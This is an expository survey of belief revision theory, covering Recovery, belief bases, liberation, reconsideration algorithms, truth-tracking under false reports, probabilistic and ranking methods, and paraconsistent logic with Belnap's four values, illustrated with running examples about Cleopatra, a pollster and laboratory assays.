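Defenders of Recovery appeal to minimal loss. In *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, Olsson describes a principle of "minimum mutilation", under which removing a belief and immediately adding it back should lose no information. That fits simple cases, such as someone who loses and then regains the belief that they have a dollar in their pocket. But Recovery alone doesn't keep losses small. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.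 If she gives up the belief about the car and keeps only what is common to all the largest subsets of her beliefs that don't imply it, all that survives of her belief about Shakespeare is "if my car is in front of the house, Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*". This satisfies Recovery, since finding the car there would restore her view of Shakespeare. Olsson accepts this point, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM) had made themselves, and suggests that Recovery may be necessary for minimal loss but not sufficient. Levi objected that some of the information Recovery protects has no value.

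Replacing Recovery has proved difficult. A milder condition would allow contraction to remove a belief only if that belief helps in some way to imply p, but for logically closed sets this entails Recovery. An operation called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. Of the scholar's beliefs about the car and Shakespeare, at least one could not be removed without removing the other. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem for closed sets.

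In the computer science doctoral dissertation *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration*, Johnson (2006) defends Recovery with a different version of the Cleopatra story. Someone believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter but no longer recalls why. A dinner companion who sounds like an expert says she was childless, and the person believes it. At home, they find many websites that call her a mother. Johnson thinks both original beliefs should now return, because the companion's claim was the only reason for dropping them.

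Both judgments seem right, and Pollock's distinction between defeaters explains why they differ. The friend's remark about the novel was an undercutting defeater. It removed the support for s and d, and learning that Cleopatra had a child doesn't make the novel a better source. The companion's claim was a rebutting defeater, and the websites defeat it, which reinstates the original beliefs. AGM contraction takes only K and the sentence to remove as inputs, so it can't reflect this difference, and Recovery brings s and d back regardless of why they were removed.

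### What a belief base loses

Hansson and others proposed applying the operations to a belief base instead of a closed set. Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases. Abe's base contains the beliefs that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob's contains the same belief about the party, but also the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to.

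Contraction of a base does not satisfy Recovery. Removing s ∨ d from the base {s, d} leaves nothing, and adding s ∨ d again gives only {s ∨ d}. Hansson wanted this result for the reader of the novel, but it also occurs after the dinner conversation, when s and d should return. Anything that depended on s or d is lost too. If the base also contained "if s, then q", the person would no longer have grounds for q.

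A system could imitate Recovery by adding "if p, then q" to its base for every belief q that it loses along with p. In *Improving Recovery for Belief Bases*, Johnson and Shapiro reject this remedy because the base should contain only information the system received. The conditionals would have no source, and they would bring back q only as a derived belief. Johnson and Shapiro prefer to keep the removed beliefs in a separate store and check whether the reason for removing them still holds.

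### Giving up one belief can free another

Giving up one belief can bring back another, even though this seems odd and Inclusion rules it out. In Doyle's meeting scheduler, "room 813" came back when "room 801" lost its support. In 2003, Booth, Chopra and colleagues argued in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)* that theorists had mostly taken Inclusion for granted. If one belief was the only reason for withholding another, giving up the first removes that reason, an effect they call liberation.

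In their main model, an agent keeps every sentence it has received, in order of arrival. To work out what it believes now, it goes through them from newest to oldest, accepting each one that is consistent with those it has already accepted. To give up a sentence p, it repeats this process but also skips any sentence that would make the accepted ones imply p.

Their worked example has three sentences. Applied to the steel subsidy, p is "the party will support it" and q is "Ms Smith will vote for it". The oldest report is ¬p ∧ ¬q (∧ means "and"), that neither will happen. A later report is p, and the newest is p → q, that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if the party supports it.

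| Sentence, newest first | Working out current beliefs | Giving up p |
|---|---|---|
| p → q | Accept | Accept |
| p | Accept | Skip, because it implies p |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | Skip, because it contradicts p | Accept |
| Result | p and q | Neither p nor q |

Before the change, the agent believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it. After giving up p, it believes that neither will happen. The oldest report was in the sequence all along, and only the later report p had kept it out of the agent's beliefs. AGM contraction never goes from believing p to believing ¬p, because that would violate Inclusion.

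In Booth and colleagues' model, an agent can add a new belief only if it follows from a sentence whose negation the agent believed before. Here that sentence is ¬p ∧ ¬q, and the agent had believed its negation, "p or q". However, the sequence contains only sentences and their order, so the model would reinstate the first report even if the second had come with proof that the first reporter was lying.

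Booth and colleagues also show that Inclusion makes no difference to revision. A cautious version keeps only those results the agent already believed. In the example, it leaves the agent believing only that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. If the agent then learns that the party will not support it, the agent concludes that Ms Smith will not vote for it, just as under the liberating version. They prove that revisions built with Levi's equation always agree in this way. The two versions differ only when an agent gives up a belief without accepting its negation, as the laboratory did when the notice about lot 7 cancelled an assay and supplied no new result.

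Liberating one belief can also liberate another. Johnson and Shapiro add three older sentences to the sequence. From newest to oldest, they are "if r, then p or q", r, and ¬r. At first the agent accepts r. Giving up p reinstates ¬p ∧ ¬q, which together with the conditional rules out r, so ¬r can return. No nogood contains both p and ¬r, so a program that checked only the sentences in direct conflict with p would miss the return of ¬r.

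The model doesn't record that the agent gave up p. The sentence stays in the sequence, and the agent would accept it again the next time it worked out its beliefs from the start. Booth and colleagues suggest adding an entry to the sequence for each belief given up, but leave repeated removals for later work.

### Reconsideration and the order of arrival

Two years later, Johnson and Shapiro, in *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration*, turned a similar idea into an operation for truth maintenance systems. They rank base beliefs by how much the system prefers them, regardless of when they arrived. Their version of the program stores six things:

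- the current base, B, which is consistent
- the union B∪, which contains every base belief that the system has ever received
- the removed set, X, which consists of the beliefs in B∪ that are not in B
- all the nogoods in B∪
- a preference order over B∪, from strongest to weakest
- a priority queue of removed beliefs that the program still has to process

Reconsideration finds the best consistent subset of B∪, which includes the removed beliefs. To define "best", Johnson and Shapiro give the strongest of n beliefs a score of 2ⁿ⁻¹ and halve the score at each step down the order. A consistent subset scores the sum of its members' scores, and an inconsistent one scores −1. Each belief scores more than all the weaker ones combined, so the program never removes a stronger belief to keep weaker ones, however many there are.

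They illustrate the operation with Cleopatra's children. The base starts as {s, d}, and two statements arrive, first that she had a child (s ∨ d) and then that she did not, ¬(s ∨ d). From strongest to weakest, the order is s ∨ d, ¬(s ∨ d), s, d. When each statement arrives, the program adds it and then removes the weakest member of any nogood, which may be the new statement itself.

If the denial arrives first, it outranks both s and d, so the program removes them. When the statement that she had a child arrives, the program removes the denial, which leaves only {s ∨ d}. If the statements arrive in the opposite order, s ∨ d is consistent with everything already in the base. The program then rejects the denial because it contradicts a stronger belief, which leaves {s ∨ d, s, d}.

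| Stage | Base if ¬(s ∨ d) arrives first | Base if s ∨ d arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s, d | s, d |
| After one arrival | ¬(s ∨ d) | s ∨ d, s, d |
| After both arrivals | s ∨ d | s ∨ d, s, d |
| After reconsideration | s ∨ d, s, d | s ∨ d, s, d |

The program receives the same four beliefs in both cases, so the results differ before reconsideration only because the beliefs arrive in a different order. The four beliefs score 8, 4, 2 and 1. The base {s ∨ d} scores 8, while {s ∨ d, s, d} scores 11, the highest score of any consistent selection. Reconsideration therefore restores s and d in the first case and changes nothing in the second.

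This works because the ranking doesn't depend on when the statements arrived. If the program ranked newer statements higher, as in the model of Booth and colleagues, a denial that arrived last would be the strongest belief and would exclude the other three. Reconsideration would then give different results for the two orders of arrival, because the rankings would differ.

### How the algorithm finds what to re-examine

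Working through all of B∪ takes longer as the store grows. Johnson and Shapiro's dependency-directed algorithm looks only at beliefs that a recent change might affect. When the program removes a belief, it puts it on the queue with the tag "just out". The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take the strongest belief on the queue.
2. If its tag is "just out", look through the nogoods that contain it. Find the weaker removed beliefs that these nogoods were keeping out, and put them on the queue with the tag "in?". Then take the first belief off the queue.
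3. If its tag is "in?", check whether it can return. It can if it causes no contradiction, or if removing weaker beliefs would resolve every contradiction it causes. In that case, restore it, remove those weaker beliefs, and queue them as "just out". Otherwise leave it out and take it off the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

If a belief has both tags, the program first tries to restore it, and treats it as "just out" only if that fails.

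Johnson and Shapiro trace the algorithm through an abstract example with 20 beliefs, part of which fits the laboratory well. Suppose the program believes the assays of 3 March were sound and has therefore removed three beliefs: that compound K blocks E, that K's chemical family is worth testing, and that another compound, J, blocks E. It also accepts a colleague's hunch, which implies that the family is not worth testing, and a later assay with fresh reagent, which implies that J does not block E. The later assay ranks above the belief that J blocks E, and the hunch ranks below all the other beliefs. The program then receives the notice about lot 7 and removes its belief that the assays of 3 March were sound.

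| Belief taken from the queue | What the program does | Left on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 March assays were sound (just out) | Queues the three beliefs that this one helped to exclude | K blocks E; the family is worth testing; J blocks E |
| K blocks E | Restores it, since nothing contradicts it now | The family is worth testing; J blocks E |
| The family is worth testing | Restores it and removes the hunch, which contradicts it and ranks lower | J blocks E; the hunch (just out) |
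| J blocks E | Leaves it out, because the later assay contradicts it and ranks higher | The hunch (just out) |
| The hunch (just out) | Finds nothing that the hunch was keeping out | Nothing |

Restoring a rejected belief can require the system to remove one it currently holds, as happened with the hunch. The program never examines the other two removed beliefs in the full example, because nothing in their nogoods has changed. Johnson and Shapiro expect a typical base to have possibly thousands of such unrelated nogoods, and the method saves time by skipping them.

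### What the optimality theorem assumes

Johnson and Shapiro prove that if the algorithm runs until the queue is empty, the base is optimal, meaning that no other selection from B∪ has a higher score. Every belief still in the removed set is then the weakest member of some nogood whose other members are all in the current base. The program therefore keeps a belief out only while a conflict with the current base justifies its removal, as recoverability requires.

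The proof assumes that the program starts from a consistent base, has identified every nogood in B∪, and ranks all base beliefs in a single order without ties. Johnson and Shapiro admit that such a ranking is unrealistic for practical systems. Their follow-up paper, *Reconsideration on Non-Linear Base Orderings*, shows that a partial ranking is enough if every nogood has a unique weakest member. The program can then always determine which belief to remove, even if it can't compare beliefs that never conflict.

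Ties within a nogood are harder to handle. If two equally trusted assays contradict each other, neither result is the obvious one to remove, and it is less clear which base would be optimal. Johnson and Shapiro examined one example with ties, using six strategies from SATEN, an existing belief revision program. The program revised a base by ¬a and then by the more credible a. Reconsideration improved the resulting base under five of the six strategies and made it clearly optimal under three. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single small example.

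An optimal base can also be wrong. Because each belief outweighs all weaker beliefs combined, one assay at the top of the ranking would override ten independent assays just below it. Most chemists would start to doubt the one assay, but the program would keep it unless someone changed the ranking or entered a new belief about the agreement among the ten.

The result also depends on what the system stores as a base belief. In Hansson's original story, nobody says that Cleopatra was childless, and the friend says only that the book is a novel. Suppose the base contains "the book is reliable" and "if the book is reliable, Cleopatra had a son and a daughter" instead of s and d. The friend's remark then removes the belief that the book is reliable. Later news that Cleopatra had a child doesn't conflict with the remark, so the book stays unreliable and s and d don't return. If the system stores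 s and d as separate base beliefs, it has no record that they came from the same book. Johnson discusses this problem of granularity and calls it a slippery slope, since the belief that an expert is credible rests on further beliefs.

Reconsideration handles only beliefs that the program removed to avoid a contradiction. If a user deletes p from the base, p stays in B∪, and the next reconsideration restores it unless a stronger belief conflicts with it. A group that set a hypothesis aside because it was too expensive to test would find it back in the base, since the expense doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The program would need a separate way to mark such cases.

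### Costs and repeated change

Adding the algorithm to a truth maintenance system that already computes nogoods takes little extra work. In other systems, finding the nogoods may take more work than the algorithm saves, and Johnson and Shapiro suggest reconsidering the whole union there if resources allow. The algorithm can stop at any time and resume later, because the base stays consistent and the queue records what remains to be done. It also handles stronger beliefs first, so stopping early leaves only weaker ones unsettled. But the program has to keep every base belief it has ever received, so the union never shrinks.

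AGM revision is also computationally demanding. Almeida and Casals describe it as generally co-NP-complete, a worst case much like that of Doyle's labelling problem. They add that AGM requires a preference order but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Reconsideration has the same gap, because someone has to decide where each new belief belongs in the order.

AGM also leaves open what happens when beliefs change more than once. Its operations take a belief set and a sentence and produce a new belief set, but not a new entrenchment ranking. After one revision, the postulates don't determine which beliefs the agent should give up first in the next, or whether a belief dropped in the first revision will return in the second. Reconsideration avoids the problem by keeping a single ranking of everything the system has received. Other theorists have proposed rules,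 including lexicographic and minimal revision, for changing the ranking after each new piece of information. The choice of rule affects whether a learner can recover from a false report.

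## Demoting or deleting: what a learner can recover from false data

A learner can't recover from a false report if it deleted every possibility that conflicted with the report, but it sometimes can if it only ranked those possibilities lower. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) worked out when recovery is possible. They treated rules for changing a ranking as learning methods, and asked which of them lead to the truth when every report is true, and which still do when some are false.

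In their model, a possible world is a complete answer to the question the learner is investigating. A plausibility order ranks the worlds from most to least believable, with ties allowed, and the learner believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds. Reports arrive one at a time in an endless sequence called a data stream. Any two worlds differ on at least one statement that could appear in a report.

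### Three responses to a report

In an example from Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, a pollster named Charles wonders how Mary will vote. He finds it most plausible that she will vote Democrat, less plausible that she will stay at home, and least plausible that she will vote Republican. He then hears that she will not vote Democrat. Three policies for changing his order give three results:

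- Conditioning deletes every world that conflicts with the report. Staying at home is now first and Republican second, and Democrat is gone.
- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that fit the report above all those that don't, and keeps the old order within each group. The new order is home, Republican, Democrat.
- Minimal revision moves only the best of the worlds that fit the report to the top and leaves the others as they were. The new order is home, Democrat, Republican.

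Charles now believes that Mary will stay at home, whichever policy he uses. If he then learns that she will vote after all, the first two policies lead him to conclude that she will vote Republican. Under minimal revision, he goes back to thinking that she will vote Democrat, as if he had never heard the first report. Baltag and Smets match conditioning to a source that cannot be wrong, lexicographic revision to a source that Charles trusts strongly but not absolutely, and minimal revision to a rumor that he only just believes.

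### When every report is true

Baltag and colleagues first consider streams that contain only true reports and include every reportable truth at least once. A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every such stream for that world, it eventually ranks that world alone at the top and keeps it there. Its top-ranked worlds may change any finite number of times before then. A method is universal if, for any problem that some method can solve, it can identify every world in that problem when given a suitable starting order.

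Conditioning and lexicographic revision are both universal, but minimal revision is not. A counterexample needs only three worlds and two possible reports. Suppose a machine has a worn belt, a leaking valve, or both, and a mechanic only ever reports faults that are present. No report could count against "both", so a learner who ranked it at least as high as "belt only" could never settle on "belt only". The same is true of "valve only", so the learner must start with each single-fault world ranked above "both". If the machine does have both faults, each report of a worn belt promotes "belt only" and each report of a leaking valve promotes "valve only". The learner may switch between them forever and will never reach "both", because each promotion takes account of only the latest report.

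Minimal revision does better when reports can also be negative. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) that minimal revision identifies every world from true data if there are finitely many worlds, all of them start out tied, and the negation of every possible report is also a possible report.

In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) measured the gap by simulation. They generated random problems with about five worlds and twelve possible reports, and gave each learner a random starting order and a short sequence of true reports. Conditioning found the actual world in 94% to 98% of runs, lexicographic revision in 97% to 99%, and minimal revision in 77% to 82%. Even the universal methods sometimes failed because some of the random problems had no solution.

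When the data are true, deleting worlds and demoting them work about equally well. Baccini and colleagues show that conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed from exactly the same starting orders.

### One false report and its correction

To allow for mistakes, Baltag and colleagues assume that the negation of every possible report is also a possible report. They call a stream fair if it meets three conditions:

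1. Every true statement that could be reported appears in it.
2. It contains only finitely many false reports.
3. After each false report, its negation appears at some later point.

Suppose that Mary will actually stay at home, and that Charles starts with the same order as before. He first hears, wrongly, that she will vote Republican. He then hears a correction, and after that only true reports.

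| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Democrat, home, Republican | Democrat, home, Republican | Democrat, home, Republican |
| She will vote Republican (false) | Republican | Republican, Democrat, home | Republican, Democrat, home |
| She will not vote Republican | No worlds left | Democrat, home, Republican | Democrat, Republican, home |
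| She will not vote Democrat | No worlds left | Home, Republican, Democrat | Republican, Democrat, home |
| She will not vote Republican | No worlds left | Home, Democrat, Republican | Democrat, Republican, home |

Conditioning deletes the actual world at the first report, and the correction then deletes the only remaining world. Lexicographic revision recovers from the false report. The two lower worlds keep swapping as reports repeat, but "home" stays at the top.

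Minimal revision goes wrong in a less obvious way. The correction puts "Democrat" back at the top, so Charles seems to have recovered, but "Republican" is still above "home". When he hears that Mary will not vote Democrat, he therefore concludes that she will vote Republican, even though he has already heard that she won't. From then on "home" is always last, because whenever he hears that Mary won't vote for one party, he concludes that she will vote for the other. Without the false report, Charles would have reached the truth from the same starting order.

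Charles might have succeeded with a different starting order, but Baccini and colleagues give a case in which no starting order works. It has two yes-or-no questions, p and q, and so four worlds. Even with true data, minimal revision succeeds here only if all four worlds start out tied, so suppose they do. Let p be true and q false, and let the reports be "q", "not p", "p", and then "not q" forever. This stream is fair, but the learner never settles whether p is true, even though the third report was "p". The reports about p reordered only the worlds in which q is true, because those were on top, so the other two worlds are still tied when "not q" moves them to the top.

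### Why the error leaves no trace

Under lexicographic revision, a correction cancels an error completely. If a learner receives the report p, then any other reports, and then "not p", it ends up with the same order it would have had without the first report.

Lexicographic revision ranks any two worlds by the latest report on which they differ, and uses the starting order only if no report separates them. If two worlds differ on p, they also differ on "not p", which came later. So p is never the latest report to separate two worlds, and it has no effect on the order.

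Baltag and colleagues prove this by treating a series of revisions as a single division of the worlds into ranked groups. Suppose that the reports between the error and its correction divide the worlds into groups x₁ to xₘ, from least to most plausible. The correction splits every group according to p and puts the parts where p is false on top:

x₁ ∧ p, …, xₘ ∧ p, x₁ ∧ ¬p, …, xₘ ∧ ¬p

If the learner had received p at the beginning, that report would also have split each of these parts by p. But p has the same truth value throughout each part, so one side of every split is empty, the other is the whole part, and the list stays the same. Liberatore (2024) proves this result differently in *Can we forget how we learned?*, showing that an early lexicographic revision becomes redundant once the same statement or its negation arrives later.

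The theorem for fair streams follows because there are finitely many errors, and so a last correction. After that correction, the order is as if the learner had received only the true reports. Starting with the worlds in a simple list (first, second, third and so on) is enough, because only finitely many worlds are then ahead of the actual one, and each conflicts with some true report that will eventually arrive.

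### What the theorem leaves out

A false report that nobody corrects can mislead a lexicographic learner permanently. Suppose that Charles hears first that Mary will not vote Republican, then that she will, and from then on only that she will not vote Democrat. He ends up believing that she will vote Republican and never changes his mind. The first report was true, but lexicographic revision gives priority to the later, false one.

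For a lexicographic learner, the correction also has to contradict the error. The notice about lot 7 in the laboratory example is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a claim without contradicting it, and the model cannot represent one. A learner that had accepted "K does not block E" would go on believing it until a new assay came back positive. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, shows that lexicographic revision can reverse the order of any two worlds but can never make them tied again. If the chemists had no view about K before the assay, a truth maintenance system would restore that state, but no series of reports would do so in a lexicographic learner.

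Identification in the limit also has no deadline, because the last correction may arrive after any number of reports. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to someone who has to act by a particular date. Baltag and Smets point out that a lexicographic learner may hold the complete truth without ever knowing that its beliefs have stopped changing. Caution can make matters worse. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model a stubborn learner that ignores a report until it has received it a set number of times, and prove that neither conditioning nor lexicographic revision is then universal, even with true data. A fair stream may contain a correction only once, in which case a stubborn learner can ignore it.

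Ranking worlds also takes memory, since a learner that considers 30 independent yes-or-no questions has to rank 2³⁰ of them, more than a billion. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) compares four ways of storing such an order and finds that the most compact is to keep the history of lexicographic revisions and compute the order from it when needed. The history still grows with every report, but the cancelling result lets the learner drop any report it has since received again or seen contradicted. Finding every redundant entry is harder. In the 2024 paper, Liberatore proves that checking whether the oldest entry is redundant is coNP-complete, even when the history has only two entries.

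This kind of pruning is safe only if the learner never withdraws a report. Suppose one assay shows that K blocks E, a second shows that it doesn't, and the program drops the first as redundant. If the chemists then find that the second assay used an expired reagent, the program has already deleted the first result, which should now count.

### Learners who pool their conclusions

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026) extends the model to groups of learners. They all start from the same order, each receives only some of the reports, and they combine their orders after every step. When the learners use conditioning, the group can keep only the worlds that none of them has deleted. It then reaches the truth whenever a single learner who received all the reports would.

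Lexicographic learners are harder to combine because they never delete anything. Suppose one learner has received a report that puts the actual world on top, while two others have received nothing informative and still have the starting order, which ranks a rival world above the actual one. A majority vote leaves the actual world below the rival. Keeping only the comparisons that all three agree on leaves the two worlds unranked. Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose giving priority to comparisons that some learner has reversed since the start. They conjecture that this works with true data, given a suitable starting order, but have not proved it.

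Errors cause trouble for this proposal too. In one of their examples, one learner receives a false report that reverses the starting order, and the other receives the correction, which agrees with the starting order. The correction leaves the second learner's order unchanged, so the group adopts the error. Giving priority to the learner with the later information fixes the example, but the group then has to know which reports came later, which a single learner can tell from the order of its own stream.

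### Probability zero

The same choice between deleting and demoting arises for learners who use probabilities. Suppose that Charles gives probability 0.6 to Mary voting Democrat, 0.3 to her staying at home and 0.1 to her voting Republican. In Bayesian conditioning, a learner who accepts evidence E replaces the probability of each hypothesis H with P(H | E), its probability given E. If Charles accepts as a fact that Mary will vote Republican, the other two hypotheses drop to zero. No later evidence can raise them:

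P(H ∧ E) ≤ P(H) = 0

P(H | E) = P(H ∧ E) / P(E) = 0, for any E with P(E) > 0

The correction, that Mary will not vote Republican, now has probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. The "No worlds left" entries in the table correspond to this case.

The simplest remedy is to keep the probability of every live hypothesis above zero. Charles can do this by starting each one above zero and treating as certain only that a source made a report, not that the report is true. Suppose the source is right nine times out of ten, whatever the truth is. After it reports that Mary will vote Republican, the probabilities become 0.5 for Republican, 0.33 for Democrat and 0.17 for home. If an equally reliable and independent source then denies it, they return to exactly 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Lexicographic revision always accepts the later report, whereas this method gives more weight to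 the more reliable one.

A hypothesis with a probability above zero can still be very hard to revive. If its probability is one in a million, raising it to roughly even odds takes six independent results, each ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Sometimes a learner becomes more confident of something without being able to state exactly what the evidence was. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The learner decides on a new probability for E, and then sets

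P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P_new(¬E)

If a rumor leads Charles to raise "Republican" from 0.1 to 0.8, the other two hypotheses share the remaining 0.2 in their old proportion of two to one, so they get about 0.13 and 0.07. If he later learns that the rumor was baseless, he can lower "Republican" to 0.1 again, and the others return to 0.6 and 0.3. This works because the rule never changes the proportions among hypotheses on the same side of E. For the same reason, it can't raise a hypothesis already at zero.

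Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions do something similar without probabilities. Each world gets a whole number that measures how implausible it is, and at least one world gets 0. A statement's rank is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. To accept a statement A with firmness n, the learner shifts the ranks of all the worlds where A is true by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It then separately shifts the ranks of all the worlds where A is false, again uniformly, so that the lowest becomes n.

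| | Democrat | Home | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accept "Republican" with firmness 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Accept "not Republican" with firmness 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second shift undoes the first exactly. A firmness of 0 leaves the learner with no opinion about A, which lexicographic revision can't do if the learner already has one. Reversal fails only if a world gets an infinite rank, the counterpart of probability zero.

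With either method, Charles has to know which value to restore. He could have written down the old one, but it may be wrong by now if he has since learned other things about Mary. A more thorough remedy is to keep the original probabilities and a list of the evidence. When an item on the list turns out to be unsound, the learner removes it and conditions the original probabilities on what remains. Zeros do no lasting harm, because each calculation starts from the original probabilities. After the notice about lot 7, the chemists would remove the assay, and K would return to the probability that the other evidence gives it. But they would have to store all the evidence, with links showing which items depended on lot 7.

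### Hypotheses that nobody has formulated

All of these methods work within a fixed set of possibilities. Suppose that Mary is going to vote Green, which Charles hasn't considered. He hears two true reports, first that she won't vote Democrat and then that she won't vote Republican. Conditioning leaves "home" as the only world, and lexicographic revision puts it at the top. Either way, Charles reaches a false conclusion, and he can't correct it by going back to a hypothesis he rejected, because none of them is true. The theorems assume that the actual world is in the set from the start.

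The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists are often in this position. He studied the theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, and concluded that each of them overlooked serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later scientists accepted. Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives and thinks today's fundamental theories probably have them too.

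A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Charles might give it 0.1. This keeps him from becoming certain that Mary will stay at home, but he then has to estimate how likely each report would be if the catch-all were true. That depends on what the missing hypotheses are, so any number he picks is largely a guess.

When someone suggests that Mary might vote Green, Charles has to decide how much of the 0.1 to give the new hypothesis. He also has to check it against the reports he has already received, which he can do only if he kept them.

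## Paraconsistent logic: reasoning from a store that contains contradictions

A program can safely store two contradictory reports if it treats them only as a record of what it was told. But if it uses both as premises in classical logic, every statement follows from them, a rule that logicians call explosion. A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, which allows a program to keep drawing useful conclusions from a store that contains contradictions.

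### How a contradiction spreads

Suppose the laboratory program stores both the hypothesis that compound K blocks enzyme E and the claim that it doesn't, and uses both as premises. It can then derive in four lines that reagent lot 9 has expired, which nobody has reported:

1. K blocks E. (stored)
2. K does not block E. (stored)
3. K blocks E, or lot 9 has expired. (from 1)
4. Lot 9 has expired. (from 2 and 3)

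Line 3 uses addition, the rule that an "or" statement is true if either part is true. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if at least one of two alternatives holds and the first doesn't, the second does. The same steps would also prove that lot 9 has not expired. A program that answers "yes" whenever it can derive a statement would therefore answer "yes" to every question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits this argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. In the late fifteenth century, a school of logicians in Cologne rejected it because they did not accept disjunctive syllogism, which many modern paraconsistent logics also reject.

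No general algorithm can detect every contradiction, so a program can't rely on removing them all before it reasons. Sometimes it is also unclear which claim to remove. An author who has carefully checked every statement in a book may believe each one and still reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. Those beliefs can't all be true, yet the author has no reason to give up any particular one. Philosophers call this the paradox of the preface. Similarly, a laboratory may trust each of a thousand assay results and still expect at least one to be wrong.

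### Belnap's four values

In 1977, the American logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer might answer questions from the reports of several sources, some of them mistaken. For each basic statement, the computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any source has denied it. This gives four values:

- **T** (told true): at least one source has affirmed the statement and none has denied it.
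- **F** (told false): at least one source has denied it and none has affirmed it.
- **B** (told both): some source has affirmed it and some source has denied it.
- **N** (told neither): no source has reported on it.

The computer works out the values of compound statements from the values of their parts. Negation swaps affirmation and denial. A conjunction counts as affirmed if both parts are affirmed, and as denied if at least one part is denied. A disjunction counts as affirmed if at least one part is affirmed, and as denied if both are denied. The first table covers negation and conjunction, and the second covers disjunction.

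| X | ¬X | X ∧ T | X ∧ B | X ∧ N | X ∧ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | B | N | F |
| B | B | B | B | F | F |
| N | N | N | F | N | F |
| F | T | F | F | F | F |

| X | X ∨ T | X ∨ B | X ∨ N | X ∨ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| B | T | B | T | B |
| N | T | T | N | N |
| F | T | B | N | F |

Suppose one assay shows that K blocks E and another shows that it doesn't. A third shows that compound L blocks E, and nobody has tested compound M. The program would answer questions about them as follows:

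| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does K block E? | | B |
| Does L block E? | | T |
| Do K and L both block E? | B ∧ T | B |
| Does K or L block E? | B ∨ T | T |
| Do K and M both block E? | B ∧ N | F |
| Does K or M block E? | B ∨ N | T |

The conflict over K doesn't affect the answer about L. The last two answers follow from the rules, though they look odd. "K and M both block E" counts as denied because one assay found that K doesn't block E, and it doesn't count as affirmed because nobody has affirmed that M does. "K or M blocks E" gets an unqualified T, although its only support is an assay that another assay contradicts, so a chemist who saw only the T would not know about the conflict.

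In Belnap's logic, a conclusion follows from premises if it has the value T or B whenever all the premises do. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a reference page from a library for testing theorem-proving programs, calls T and B the designated values. Explosion fails because "K blocks E" can have the value B while "lot 9 has expired" has the value F. "K blocks E" and its negation are then both designated, but "lot 9 has expired" is not.

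N means that no source has reported on a statement, but a computer can also fail to read a report that exists. *How a computer might think* (2026) discusses logics with a fifth value for queries that the computer can't answer. In a store of rejected hypotheses, such a value would keep a failed search from suggesting that nobody had tested the hypothesis.

### Conflicting reports and true contradictions

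The value B records that the computer has received both an affirmation and a denial. It doesn't imply that K both blocks E and fails to block it. One of the two assays of K is presumably wrong, and the database doesn't show which. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) describes the system as an information-based logic, which governs the conclusions a computer may draw from its database.

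The philosopher Graham Priest goes further and accepts that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. A standard candidate is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Priest's Logic of Paradox, published in 1979, has the values true, false and both. Its tables for negation, "and" and "or" match Belnap's with N left out, but for Priest "both" can mean that a statement really is true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can use the same tables without accepting that view, by reading the values as a record of what people believe or have heard. Even a dialetheist could treat the conflict over K as an ordinary laboratory error.

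### A language model as the source

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of Belnap's kind that gets its basic facts from a language model. For each statement, the program asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. In the paper's example, the model could not verify that America was discovered in 1492, because other people had reached America earlier, and could not refute it, because the date is right from a European point of view. The model may also fail to give a usable answer to either question, so the system has nine values instead of four.

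In a test of the logical part, the program started with 228 statements about the safety of medicines and inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, which exposed errors such as the inference that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The contradictions did not spread to the rest of the store.

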